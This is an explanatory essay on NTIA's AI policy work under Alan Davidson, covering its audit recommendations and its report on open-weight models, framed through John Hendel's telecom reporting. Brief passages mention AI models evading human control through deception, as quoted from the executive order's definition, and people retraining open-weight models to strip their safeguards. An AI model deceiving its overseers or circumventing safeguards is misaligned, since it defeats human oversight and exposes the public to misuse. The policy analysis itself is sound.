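# John Hendel's coverage of NTIA's AI policy work under Alan Davidson

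## John Hendel's reporting and the agency he covers

John Hendel is a technology reporter at Politico, a Washington news organisation. He mainly covers telecom policy, including broadband subsidies, the airwaves and the federal agencies that control them. One of those agencies is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a branch of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecom and internet policy. Under Alan Davidson, who led it from early 2022 to January 2025, NTIA also worked on artificial intelligence. It published two AI reports in 2024. One covered how outsiders could check AI systems and hold someone responsible for them, and the other covered AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The Trump administration has since used the broadband money that NTIA distributes to put pressure on states with AI laws it opposes.

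Earlier in his career, Hendel covered technology and media policy on Capitol Hill for Communications Daily, a trade publication on telecom regulation, according to The Week's *John Hendel* page. Prowly's *John Hendel*, an entry in a database for publicists, lists him as a tech reporter at Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals. *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), the November 2025 edition of Politico's Morning Tech newsletter, lists him among the team.

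### What NTIA can and cannot do

NTIA describes itself first as an adviser. Arielle Roth, who has run the agency since mid-2025, told an audience of engineers that it is "principally responsible for advising the President" on telecommunications and information policy (Roth, 2026, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Princeton NextG Symposium*). This advice can matter a good deal when the White House wants it, but no company has to follow it.

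NTIA has firmer authority over spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry phone calls, satellite links and military radar, but it shares that authority with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, NTIA manages the federal government's own use of spectrum, while the FCC manages all other use, including by commercial users and state and local governments. Mobile carriers, for example, get their licences from the FCC.

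NTIA gained influence in Washington because of the money it was given to manage. *The Exit Interview* (Taglang, 2025) recounts that Congress put the agency in charge of $48.2 billion for internet access in the 2021 infrastructure law. Most of that, $42.45 billion, is for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which makes grants to states to connect homes and businesses that lack adequate service. NTIA assigned each state and territory a share, and Davidson told a House committee in 2023 that the agency had announced the shares that June. Each state then drew up a plan, chose projects and who would build them, and sent a final proposal to NTIA for approval.

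By the end of 2024, NTIA had obligated all the available BEAD money, formally committing it to the states. Project approvals lagged well behind. When Davidson left in January 2025, NTIA had approved final proposals from only Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware, and the other states were still waiting for approval or writing their proposals. This mattered because a new administration could still try to change the terms on which states would spend the money.

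BEAD's terms, as Davidson left them, set a policy of favouring fiber-optic cable for its speed and long life, as Broadband Breakfast's *Evan Feinman Out at Commerce Department’s NTIA* explains, though fiber costs more to lay than other technologies. States could pay for another technology where they judged fiber too expensive or where no fiber company wanted the job.

NTIA has no general regulatory power over AI companies. It cannot license a model, order a developer to submit to an audit, or fine anyone who refuses. It can ask questions and publish its conclusions. The usual first step is a request for comment, a formal, nonbinding notice in which an agency puts questions to the public before it writes a policy. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked for views on "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other" measures, which industry, Congress or another agency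 would have to adopt. By 2026 Roth was counting support for the administration's push for "America's AI dominance" as part of NTIA's core mission, alongside broadband and spectrum, but including it in the mission gave the agency no additional legal authority.

### Alan Davidson and the turn to AI

Davidson had worked on internet policy in advocacy, business and government before he joined NTIA. *Alan Davidson*, a biography from the Colorado tech-policy centre Silicon Flatirons, lists him as associate director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, during some of the earliest internet policy debates. He started Google's public policy office in Washington and ran the company's government relations in North and South America for seven years, until 2012. He also directed the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank, served as the Commerce Department's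 first director of digital economy under President Obama, and was a vice president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He therefore knew both the advocacy groups and the companies that would later answer his agency's questions about AI.

Davidson launched the AI work at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023 with *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability* (Davidson, 2023), and the request for comment came out the same week. Six months later, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which gave the Commerce Department a second assignment, to consult the public and send the president recommendations on foundation models within 270 days. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products.

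Davidson opened that consultation in December 2023 at an event held by the Center for Democracy and Technology, his former employer. Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023) reported that he promised pragmatic policies that would fit AI's technical, economic and legal realities. It also reported that congressional Republicans were warning the administration about what to avoid. In the reports that followed, NTIA recommended independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems and supported the publication of model weights as long as the government monitored emerging risks.

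By Davidson's own account, AI was still a small part of the job. In his farewell essay, *Technology in Service of Human Progress*, Davidson (2025) wrote that no tech policy issue was more pressing than how governments respond to AI, but he discussed it only after long passages on broadband and spectrum. Taglang's interview is stronger evidence. Asked which accomplishments would last longest, Davidson picked the broadband program, the work on wireless leadership and the strengthening of NTIA itself. He mentioned AI once in that answer, as one of the emerging issues for which the agency had hired policy experts.

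### What Hendel has reported

The Benton Institute, a broadband nonprofit, summarises Hendel's articles on its *John Hendel* page, which includes one story that names Davidson. In that story, from around the start of 2022, Hendel reported that Democrats were preparing another attempt to confirm three Biden nominees whom Republican objections had stalled during 2021: Gigi Sohn for the FCC, Alvaro Bedoya for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Davidson for NTIA. All three nominations had expired when the Senate's December session ended. The Senate confirmed Davidson soon afterwards, but Sohn's nomination became a harder fight. In a later story, Hendel described a coalition of Republicans, moderate Democrats and telecom industry allies pressing swing Democrats to oppose Sohn, in part by calling the nominee an "anti-police radical".

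Many of the other stories are about subsidies and whether anyone is overseeing them. In 2021 Hendel wrote that states and cities were allocating more than $10 billion in federal pandemic relief to broadband before the federal government had reliable maps of who lacked service. In January 2022 he covered a House hearing at which members of both parties questioned Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack about a $1.15 billion round of rural broadband loans and grants, and about how the administration would coordinate the larger sums to come. In an older piece on the farm bill, from when the other party held the White House, a Senate Republican aide made much the same complaint and wanted guidance from Congress to avoid "another boondoggle".

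Hendel has covered funding shortfalls as closely as new funding. The Benton Institute also summarises his reporting on the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal discount on internet bills that more than 22 million households stood to lose in an election year. Democrats wanted to renew it, but Republicans worried that Biden would claim credit. Another story covers small rural carriers that were still using Chinese network equipment years after the government had told them to remove it. The carriers said the money Congress had promised was too little and was coming too slowly.

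In 2024 Hendel's coverage began to feature Elon Musk and Brendan Carr. Before the election he wrote about ties between Musk and a federal telecom official who could help send billions of dollars to Musk's company if Donald Trump won. He then covered Trump's choice of Carr to chair the FCC. *A federal agency goes full Trumpist* later described how Carr was using the commission to pursue the president's disputes.

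The Hendel story most closely related to Davidson's NTIA came two months after Davidson left. Prowly lists it under Hendel's name, and a citation in *130 Days of Elon Musk*, from Senator Warren's office, dates it to 16 March 2025. Hendel reported on a long email that Evan Feinman, who had directed BEAD, sent to former colleagues when leaving the Commerce Department. According to the Benton Institute's *Top broadband official exits Commerce Department with sharp Musk warning*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised to review BEAD and remove any preference for particular technologies such as fiber. Feinman warned that this would enrich Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and leave rural households with worse connections.

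In the email, Feinman was content to see the program lose its Biden-era requirements on climate resilience, labor and middle-class affordability. He wrote that his own side had inserted them for "messaging/political purposes". He wanted Washington to drop the needless rules and leave states free to choose the best connections for their residents.

Republicans responded that low-orbit satellites can get people online sooner and for less money, Broadband Breakfast reports. The two sides were partly counting different costs, since Republicans meant the public cost of connecting people and Feinman meant "higher costs to the household paying the bill". His warning was also a forecast, because Lutnick had not yet said what a technology-neutral program would involve. Still, Christopher Ali, a professor of telecommunications at Penn State, called it "a very important warning" in Communications Daily's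 *BEAD at Significant Risk That Rules Changes Will Benefit SpaceX* (2025). The article also reports worries about Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware, the three states that had finished the process under the old rules.

AI first appeared in Hendel's traceable work in May 2025, in a story about a budget bill. *E&C Republicans clear sweeping tech plans in party-line vote* covered a session of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees both NTIA and the FCC. Democrats offered other ideas on spectrum and proposed to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation, but every proposal failed. The communications section passed 29 to 24 (Axios, 2025). It also renewed the FCC's authority to auction spectrum for ten years and set aside $500 million to modernise the Commerce Department's computer systems, partly with AI. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, justified the moratorium as a guardrail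 for that investment. The privacy association IAPP attributes his remark to Politico without naming the reporter, so it may or may not have come from Hendel's story.

A later Hendel headline, *AI is coming for our wireless networks*, is mainly about AI and connects it to telecom. The Benton Institute and Prowly list no stories by Hendel about NTIA's 2023 request for comment or its two 2024 AI reports, though much of his work is behind the Politico Pro paywall.

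Hendel's colleagues at Politico did cover Davidson on AI. Steven Overly interviewed him about spectrum and AI accountability for the Politico Tech podcast, in *The hot commodity behind AI-powered tech*. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024), a Morning Tech edition that Hendel and two others helped with, mentioned Davidson only for announcing a meeting on children's online safety. He announced it at a Silicon Flatirons conference seven weeks before NTIA's own report on audits. Senator John Hickenlooper endorsed auditing standards for AI at the same conference. The newsletter covered Hickenlooper's proposal in a separate item and did not connect it with NTIA.

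### A telecom reporter's questions, applied to AI

Hendel has not expressed any of the views in the analysis that follows. He has reported repeatedly on who gets the money, which agency has the power, and what Congress will allow. Those questions are also useful for understanding NTIA's work on AI, and their answers explain much of what happened there.

NTIA had less power over AI than over spectrum, where it shares authority with the FCC. Its AI mandate was to make recommendations, which others would have to carry out. Davidson pointed out that not every recommendation in the audit report required legislation, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Other agencies can act under laws they already administer, but NTIA still depended on their willingness to do so and on a president who wanted them to.

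After the White House changed hands, the aim reversed, but the division of work among agencies looked similar. In November 2025 Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui of Politico obtained a draft executive order against state AI laws. In Miller's summary, the Justice Department would sue, the FTC would investigate, the FCC would consider a disclosure standard, and the commerce secretary would publish a review of "onerous" state laws. The draft also involved NTIA, through a role for federal broadband funds.

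Senators delayed Davidson's appointment for months, and Congress passed no law turning NTIA's advice into duties for AI companies. But Congress was also reluctant to give the next administration what it wanted. A month after the committee vote that Hendel covered, a Senate committee proposed withholding broadband money from states that regulate AI (Axios, 2025). The full Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove this proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

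The question of money carries over best. The AI reports came with no grants and no threat of losing one, while BEAD comes with both. Feinman's email shows that officials had been attaching side goals to BEAD from the start. A condition about state AI laws goes much further than one about climate resilience, because it tries to limit what a legislature may enact on an unrelated subject. Attaching conditions to grants is a familiar method, however, and it works only while the money is unspent. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion was still on hold in June 2026 and that Roth had promised lawmakers new guidance that summer.

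A telecom reporter's questions about budgets and committee votes are much less help with the substance of the two AI reports. It takes evidence about the technology to judge whether an outside auditor can learn anything useful about an AI system, or whether publishing a model's weights adds danger beyond what closed models already make possible.

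## The case for independent audits of AI systems

NTIA's case for audits began with the problem that people who buy an AI system, or whose lives it affects, often cannot tell whether it works as its maker says. In *AI Accountability*, the Pittsburgh launch speech, Davidson (2023) pointed to mortgage algorithms whose hidden biases had led to more denials for communities of color, and to hiring tools that screened applicants for "personality traits" and violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. NTIA had no power to stop either. Davidson said its job was to think about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it already says.

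### Thirty-four questions and about 1,447 comments

The Federal Register (2023) published NTIA's notice on 13 April, with 34 questions and a deadline of 12 June. Questions 1 to 8 asked what audits and similar checks are for, and whether they can achieve much without legal standards. Questions 9 to 14 asked which existing systems, such as those in finance and cybersecurity, might serve as models. Questions 15 to 19 asked where in an AI system's supply chain, and when in its life, the checks should happen. Questions 20 to 23 covered the records developers should keep and how auditors should report results. Questions 24 to 29 covered obstacles, including cost, trade secrets and the lack of measurable standards, and questions 30 to 34 asked what government should fund, encourage or require.

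The notice also distinguished assessments from audits. An assessment often means a company's review of its own system, while an audit often means an outsider's review against accepted benchmarks. Some auditors work with the developer and see the model and its data, while others must test the system from outside without the developer's help.

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or their representatives, according to NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). Industry supplied about 48 percent of the institutional comments, advocacy nonprofits 37 percent and research organisations 15 percent.

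Most individual commenters wrote about issues other than audits, and nearly half objected to developers training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report, which NTIA published on 27 March 2024 with Ellen Goodman as principal author, left copyright largely to the Copyright Office and the patent office, so the most common public complaint had little effect on the recommendations.

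Organisations disagreed over whether audits should be compulsory. The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, wanted mandatory audits, while the US Chamber of Commerce thought voluntary ones were enough. Businesses also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. PwC, an accounting firm that could expect to sell such services, wanted companies to disclose whether they had had an outside review. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing but supported licensing for much more capable future models. BSA, a software trade group, supported requiring companies to assess their own high-risk systems, without an outside auditor.

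The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued against rules that rely mainly on audits, saying such rules tend to strengthen the biggest companies. They wanted developers to prove that their products were not harmful.

### From disclosure to consequences

Goodman treats accountability as a chain that starts with information about what data went into a system, what the system is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Some of this would go to the public, perhaps on a standard form like a nutrition label. More sensitive material, such as the model itself, might go only to evaluators under controls that protect privacy and trade secrets.

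Independent evaluators then test the system. They may audit it against stated criteria or attack it to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. Finally, someone has to act on the results, whether a regulator, a court or a customer who chooses another product. NTIA emphasized the need for this last step: "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

Evaluators can ask whether an AI system does what its maker claims, or whether it is good enough regardless of those claims. The first question lends itself to a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law already punishes false advertising. The second is harder because someone has to decide what "good enough" means.

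Suppose a company claims that its software for ranking job applicants meets the four-fifths rule. Under this federal rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. The company discloses the software's training data, test results and intended uses to an employer, and the employer records any changes it makes. An auditor then compares the selection rates. If the software advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 percent and the claim is false.

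The auditor may not have the numbers, though. According to the Federal Register notice, a new, custom-built hiring tool has no track record. A vendor may hold data from other customers that the employer lacks, or may have collected little to protect applicants' privacy. A tool can also satisfy the four-fifths rule without identifying good employees, which an audit confined to bias could miss. The notice cites work by Alene Rhea and colleagues, who found that personality tests used in automated hiring were not valid.

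If the audit shows that the vendor's claim was false, the Federal Trade Commission can bring a deception case. The employer may face a discrimination claim, and other employers can avoid the product. It is less clear how the vendor and the employer should share the blame. Salesforce, which sells general-purpose business software, told NTIA that the customer decides how to use a tool and knows the risk to the people affected. Goodman left most questions about AI liability to courts, agencies and legislatures.

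New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. NTIA proposed extending such audits to other high-risk uses and building the rest of its AI accountability system around them.

### The eight recommendations

The report groups its recommendations under guidance, support and regulatory requirements. It states that some of them would require action by Congress and only implies this for others.

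| Recommendation | What agencies could do themselves | Where Congress came in |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for audits and auditors | Write them with outside groups | New authority, if an agency lacked it |
| Standard disclosures, such as "nutrition labels" | Develop common formats | Not necessary, though a law could speed things up |
| Liability | Convene experts and recommend how existing rules apply | Congress, along with states and courts, would define new rules |
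| People and tools | Share the data, computing power and expertise they had | Funding for the AI Safety Institute and a National AI Research Resource |
| Research on testing | Build on existing programs | Money for larger ones |
| Required audits of high-risk systems | Order them where existing law allowed | New powers for agencies without them |
| Capacity across government, including registries of audits and incidents | Add the work to existing agencies | A new regulator, if lawmakers wanted one |
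| AI standards for federal contractors and grantees | Set terms for contracts and grants | No specific request |

Davidson told reporters that "high risk" would look different in each sector, Axios (2024) reported. His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health. The report's category is wider and includes systems with a high risk of harming people's rights. The hiring tool would plausibly qualify under the report's wording, but most people would not picture it on hearing Davidson's examples.

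### The comparison with financial audits

Davidson (2024) compared AI audits to the financial audits that help investors trust a company's accounts. He was speaking at Yale Law School on the day the report came out, in a speech titled *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*. "We can tell if a company actually has the money it claims," he said, because accountants broadly agree on their practices and a system exists for accrediting auditors and holding them responsible. He said AI needed the same kind of system.

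The argument for audits was also commercial. Audits would let developers show that their products worked, which would give buyers more confidence. In Pittsburgh, Davidson had said that policy was necessary to create this trust in finance and "may be necessary for AI". In his later Yale speech, he took a firmer position, saying that government "ought to require" independent audits of the highest-risk systems.

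The comparison is useful because it shows how many rules and institutions a financial audit depends on. Management first certifies claims about the company's finances and internal controls, and an independent auditor then checks them. The Securities and Exchange Commission recognises accounting standards written by a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers audit firms, inspects them and can discipline them. Some commenters wanted close copies of these arrangements for AI, including an oversight board for auditors and a yearly review of each public company's controls over AI risk.

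But financial auditors follow fairly uniform practices. An AI auditor might have to examine accuracy, discrimination, privacy and security, and might need different methods for a self-driving car and an exam-scoring program. NTIA acknowledged this in its 2023 notice, which contrasted financial auditing with the much more varied reviews of companies' environmental and social performance. The agency expected AI checks to be varied too, at least in the near term, and AI auditing in 2024 did look more like those reviews than like financial auditing. Goodman quotes a warning from academic researchers that environmental and social certifications risk becoming "cheap talk" when nobody is sure what the auditor is auditing.

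### Objections from the commenters

The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, opposed mandatory outside audits in employment because "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for judging bias did not yet exist. Databricks, a data and AI company, argued more generally that the "AI audit ecosystem is not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits." BSA added that audits would vary widely in quality if auditors used different benchmarks.

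Goodman accepted most of this. The report calls the shortage of agreed technical standards a barrier and notes that an international standard usually takes about three years to write. It recommends speeding up that work, bringing in more people from outside industry, and having auditors publish their methods in the meantime so that others can judge them. Getting more people involved would not be simple, since buying access to the standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700. Some standards also explain how to measure a risk without saying how much risk is too much, and the report relies on law and regulation to set that limit.

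The Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The report said government and industry could reduce this by sharing standards, building on companies' internal reviews and limiting auditors to specific questions where they did not need all the underlying data. It also cited the Certification Working Group, which considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. That is a fair answer for a company training a large model, but a much weaker one for a small business that has adapted someone else's model and never had a large development budget. The report gives no estimate of its own of what an audit would cost such a business.

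The most troubling objection is that audits may reassure people without testing much. Mozilla, Davidson's former employer, warned of "audit-washing" when auditors lack independence or access. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another former employer, pointed out that companies may prefer undemanding auditors. NTIA almost certainly knew of this problem, because Goodman and a co-author, Julia Trehu, had coined the term "audit-washing" in a 2023 law review article.

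The report's remedies include professional certification, rules on conflicts of interest, public support for independent testers, and government inspection as a backstop. Goodman concedes that these conflict with one another. Strict independence rules shrink an already small pool of auditors and could raise prices, which strengthens the objection about cost, while looser rules produce more auditors but weaker audits.

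### Requiring audits before standards exist

NTIA and opponents of mandatory audits disagreed mainly about when to require them. Opponents wanted standards and qualified auditors first. NTIA thought a legal requirement would help create both, since companies would have to hire auditors, giving more people a reason to train for the work and agree on methods.

NTIA's fact sheet made the policy sound more settled than it was. In it, NTIA (2024) said that federal agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems. The full report recommends requiring evaluations "as needed". In the report, NTIA acknowledges that auditing all high-risk systems may not yet be feasible and that "requirements may need delayed implementation". The report's position was therefore closer to its critics' than the headlines suggested, although NTIA still expected what it called "forcing functions" to speed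 up the field.

History gives this some support, since companies had to undergo audits long before much of the system that Davidson admired existed. The 1929 stock market crash led to the first requirements for public companies to report their finances and undergo audits, but the SEC did not recognise the present accounting standards board until 1973, and Congress created the auditors' oversight board only in 2002. Congress acted after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, which showed that companies can undergo required audits for decades and still mislead investors. Reviews of environmental and social performance are a milder precedent. Goodman found that they had become more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reporting.

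Outsiders have also learned useful things about AI by testing it. Since 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has tested the accuracy of private companies' facial recognition software. It has found differences in accuracy by race and gender across many algorithms. But facial recognition is a narrow task with a measurable answer. A general-purpose model has far more uses, many of them unpredictable, and GovAI, a research group, told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models.

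Europe faced the same shortage. Its Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Mozilla warned European officials in 2023 that few organisations were ready to do the work and that many likely auditors had ties to the industry. A legal deadline may eventually increase the supply of auditors, but companies have to hire whoever is available when the deadline arrives.

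The strongest case for moving early is therefore limited to checking specific claims. An auditor can check the hiring vendor's claim about the four-fifths rule, for example, before there is general agreement on what makes AI trustworthy. The report suggests considering such checks before release for certain high-risk systems. But a vendor can respond by claiming less, so someone would also have to decide which claims it must make.

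Congress has not passed a law requiring AI audits, so NTIA's theory that a federal mandate would bring better standards and more auditors has not had a real test.

### What became of the recommendations

Most of the government work that the report recommended was already under way when it appeared. NIST had set up the AI Safety Institute a month earlier, in February 2024. The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. NIST was also running working groups on managing AI risk, and the White House budget office had drafted rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. NTIA had not started this work, but it could endorse and encourage it.

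Some of it rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave NIST its tasks on AI testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The recommendations that depended on Congress fared worst. Congress gave no general new authority to agencies that lacked the power to order AI audits, and it set no federal rule for dividing liability between a company that builds an AI system and one that uses it.

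## The case for monitoring open-weight models without restricting them

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NTIA 270 days to recommend what the government should do about models whose weights have been published. NTIA advised leaving them unrestricted for now and watching for danger. A developer can't fix or withdraw the copies of a model that other people have downloaded, whereas a vendor can fix or stop selling a hiring tool that fails an audit. NTIA's advice therefore makes sense only if the government would see the danger early enough to act.

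### What Biden asked for

The order required NTIA to ask, among other things, what happens when people remove the safeguards from a published model, how openness helps research, and which voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage the risks.

News stories mostly called the subject "open source AI", but the assignment covered only "dual-use foundation models". The order (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples are helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear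 weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards does not take a model outside the definition.

In practice NTIA seems to have gone mostly by size. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency called Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model, but it also concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. It set the lower limit at 10 billion parameters while admitting that size was a poor guide. The assignment therefore covered Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but not the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which beat it on several benchmarks.

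Davidson opened the consultation on 13 December 2023. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (Davidson, 2023), he quoted a venture capitalist who said, "You don't open source the Manhattan Project." Davidson thought the comparison might be extreme, but he took seriously both that worry and the opposite one, that a handful of companies would control access to the most important models. NTIA issued a request for comment in February 2024 and received 332 written responses (NTIA, 2024), less than a quarter of the number it had received on audits. It published the report on 30 July, four days after the 270-day deadline.

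### What publication changes

When a company keeps its weights private, users send their requests to computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban an account, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. A company that publishes its weights gives up these abilities, because people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees nothing. They can also retrain it, which costs far less than building a model from scratch, and some will do so to remove the safeguards. Closed models' safeguards fail too, but the company can respond when they do.

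Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Mistral distributed Mixtral over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so deleting the model from a hosting site would not have stopped people from sharing it.

Many users want a model that its developer cannot watch or withdraw. A hospital, for example, can run such a model without sending patient records to anyone. Developers can also choose something between open and closed release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or widening access in stages and checking for problems at each stage.

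### Marginal risk

NTIA asked about the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose.

NTIA thought fraudulent emails might be among the more significant near-term cyber risks. But publishing a model that can write them adds no marginal risk if people can already get equally convincing ones from a closed chatbot, ordinary software or a much smaller AI model. And if a model that is already public can write them, the government would gain little by blocking the next one. NTIA therefore counted only the risk that future open models would add to that of open models already in circulation.

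The comments quoted in NTIA's *Background* chapter include endorsements of this approach from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. But Davidson told Axios that the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems "very precisely".

Comparing each model to those already public also creates a problem, because every release raises the baseline. A series of small steps could lead to a dangerous capability without any single step looking large. NTIA partly recognized this when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another, but its three conditions for marginal risk include no way to add up the steps.

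### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds chosen in advance, and act if a risk crossed them. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter gives the details.

To collect evidence, officials would, among other steps, test the leading models, both closed and open, and pay for outside research. Where existing law allowed, agencies could compel audits, as NTIA had proposed for high-risk systems in its earlier report. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.

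As part of its evaluation, the government would estimate what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could ban the public release of a class of models, or allow access only through a service that the developer runs. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and reduce the risks in other ways, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

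NTIA worked through one example in an appendix, the risk that AI guidance lets more people build a weapon and so makes a domestic attack more likely. Specialists would test leading models and track how much training a person still needs with the model's help, from a doctorate down to none. They would also track how hard the materials are to get. The responsible agency would then look up the combination of the two findings in a grid.

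Under the grid, the agency should do nothing if the task still takes a doctorate and the law already controls the materials tightly. If a master's degree is enough and specialist suppliers can legally sell the materials without restriction, the agency should consider restricting either the materials or the relevant class of models. If an average adult could succeed despite tight controls on materials, the only remaining option is to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already restricted.

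Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 combinations, which is a lot for a report that Axios summed up as a decision to embrace open source AI. However, NTIA called the grid an illustration and left the real thresholds to agencies with the relevant expertise. It also said the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

### Openness and restriction

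Training a leading model takes resources that few organisations have. Open weights let a small company adapt such a model to its own business and let academics study one without the developer's permission. They also address part of the access problem Mozilla had raised about audits, since outside testers can examine the model without its maker's cooperation. Security teams can build defensive tools on open-weight models and keep their data private.

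Davidson compared this to open-source software, which became safer because many people could inspect it and find bugs. The comparison is limited, and Davidson himself had called open-source AI "very different" from open-source software at the December launch. Programmers can read source code line by line, but weights are billions of numbers, and testers learn about them mostly by watching what the model does. The competition argument is also limited, because NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on top of models, but perhaps not to affect competition at the frontier.

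People who want to restrict the most capable models point out that release is irreversible. If the government delays a harmless model by mistake, the public loses some months of benefits, but the government cannot undo the mistaken release of a dangerous one. NTIA conceded much of this, writing that the evidence needed to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models in question, closed or open, had been released.

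NTIA's argument depends on monitoring closed models as well as open ones. In 2024 the best closed models were ahead of the best open ones, so a dangerous ability would probably appear first in a model whose owner could still withdraw it. The government could test the closed models, find the ability and act before an open model caught up. Banning the publication of model weights straight away would cut off research that produces evidence about the risks, could push developers abroad and might violate the First Amendment.

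This answer is reasonable for general-purpose models but weaker for specialised ones, such as tools for designing proteins or DNA. Some of these have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and a research group could publish one that had no closed predecessor to serve as a warning. Even for general-purpose models, the plan works only if the lead lasts long enough and someone in government is ready to use it.

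### After the change of president

Davidson told Axios that the monitoring could start "fairly quickly" and that its bipartisan appeal would help it last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). In a second order that month, he told officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's order had also provided for the government to collect safety-test results from some developers, which NTIA had counted as part of its evidence.

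Support for open models lasted better than the plan to monitor them. JD Vance had spoken in favour of open-source AI before becoming vice president (O'Brien, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, 2024). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for giving startups flexibility, letting organisations keep sensitive data in-house and supporting academic research (ETO, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It called for "leading open models founded on American values". It described the decision to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer", in a passage that FedScoop quoted, but called on the government to create "a supportive environment".

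In 2024 NTIA weighed three approaches to open weights: restricting them, monitoring them, or accepting or promoting them. The Action Plan's passage on open models is closest to the third. NTIA's part was to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. This is a much smaller job than running the warning system NTIA had proposed.

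The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does some of the monitoring. It tests open-weight models and compares them with closed ones, much as NTIA recommended. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model's abilities, security and safeguards but does not tie the results to a threshold at which the government would act.

A June 2026 executive order uses a threshold to determine which models it covers. It sets up voluntary disclosure of these "covered frontier models" before public release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies would share them with the government for up to 30 days, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify,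 and the commerce secretary helps develop classified tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Defense One (2026) reported. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the framework did not yet appear to cover open models.

Testing only closed models could still provide the early warning NTIA wanted, since closed models usually gain new abilities first. But such testing is only part of what NTIA proposed, and it does not settle what the government should do when an open model is about to catch up.

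### How much warning there is now

Several groups have estimated the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI matched GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to closed models of similar ability, and the difference between their release dates gives a rough estimate of the gap.

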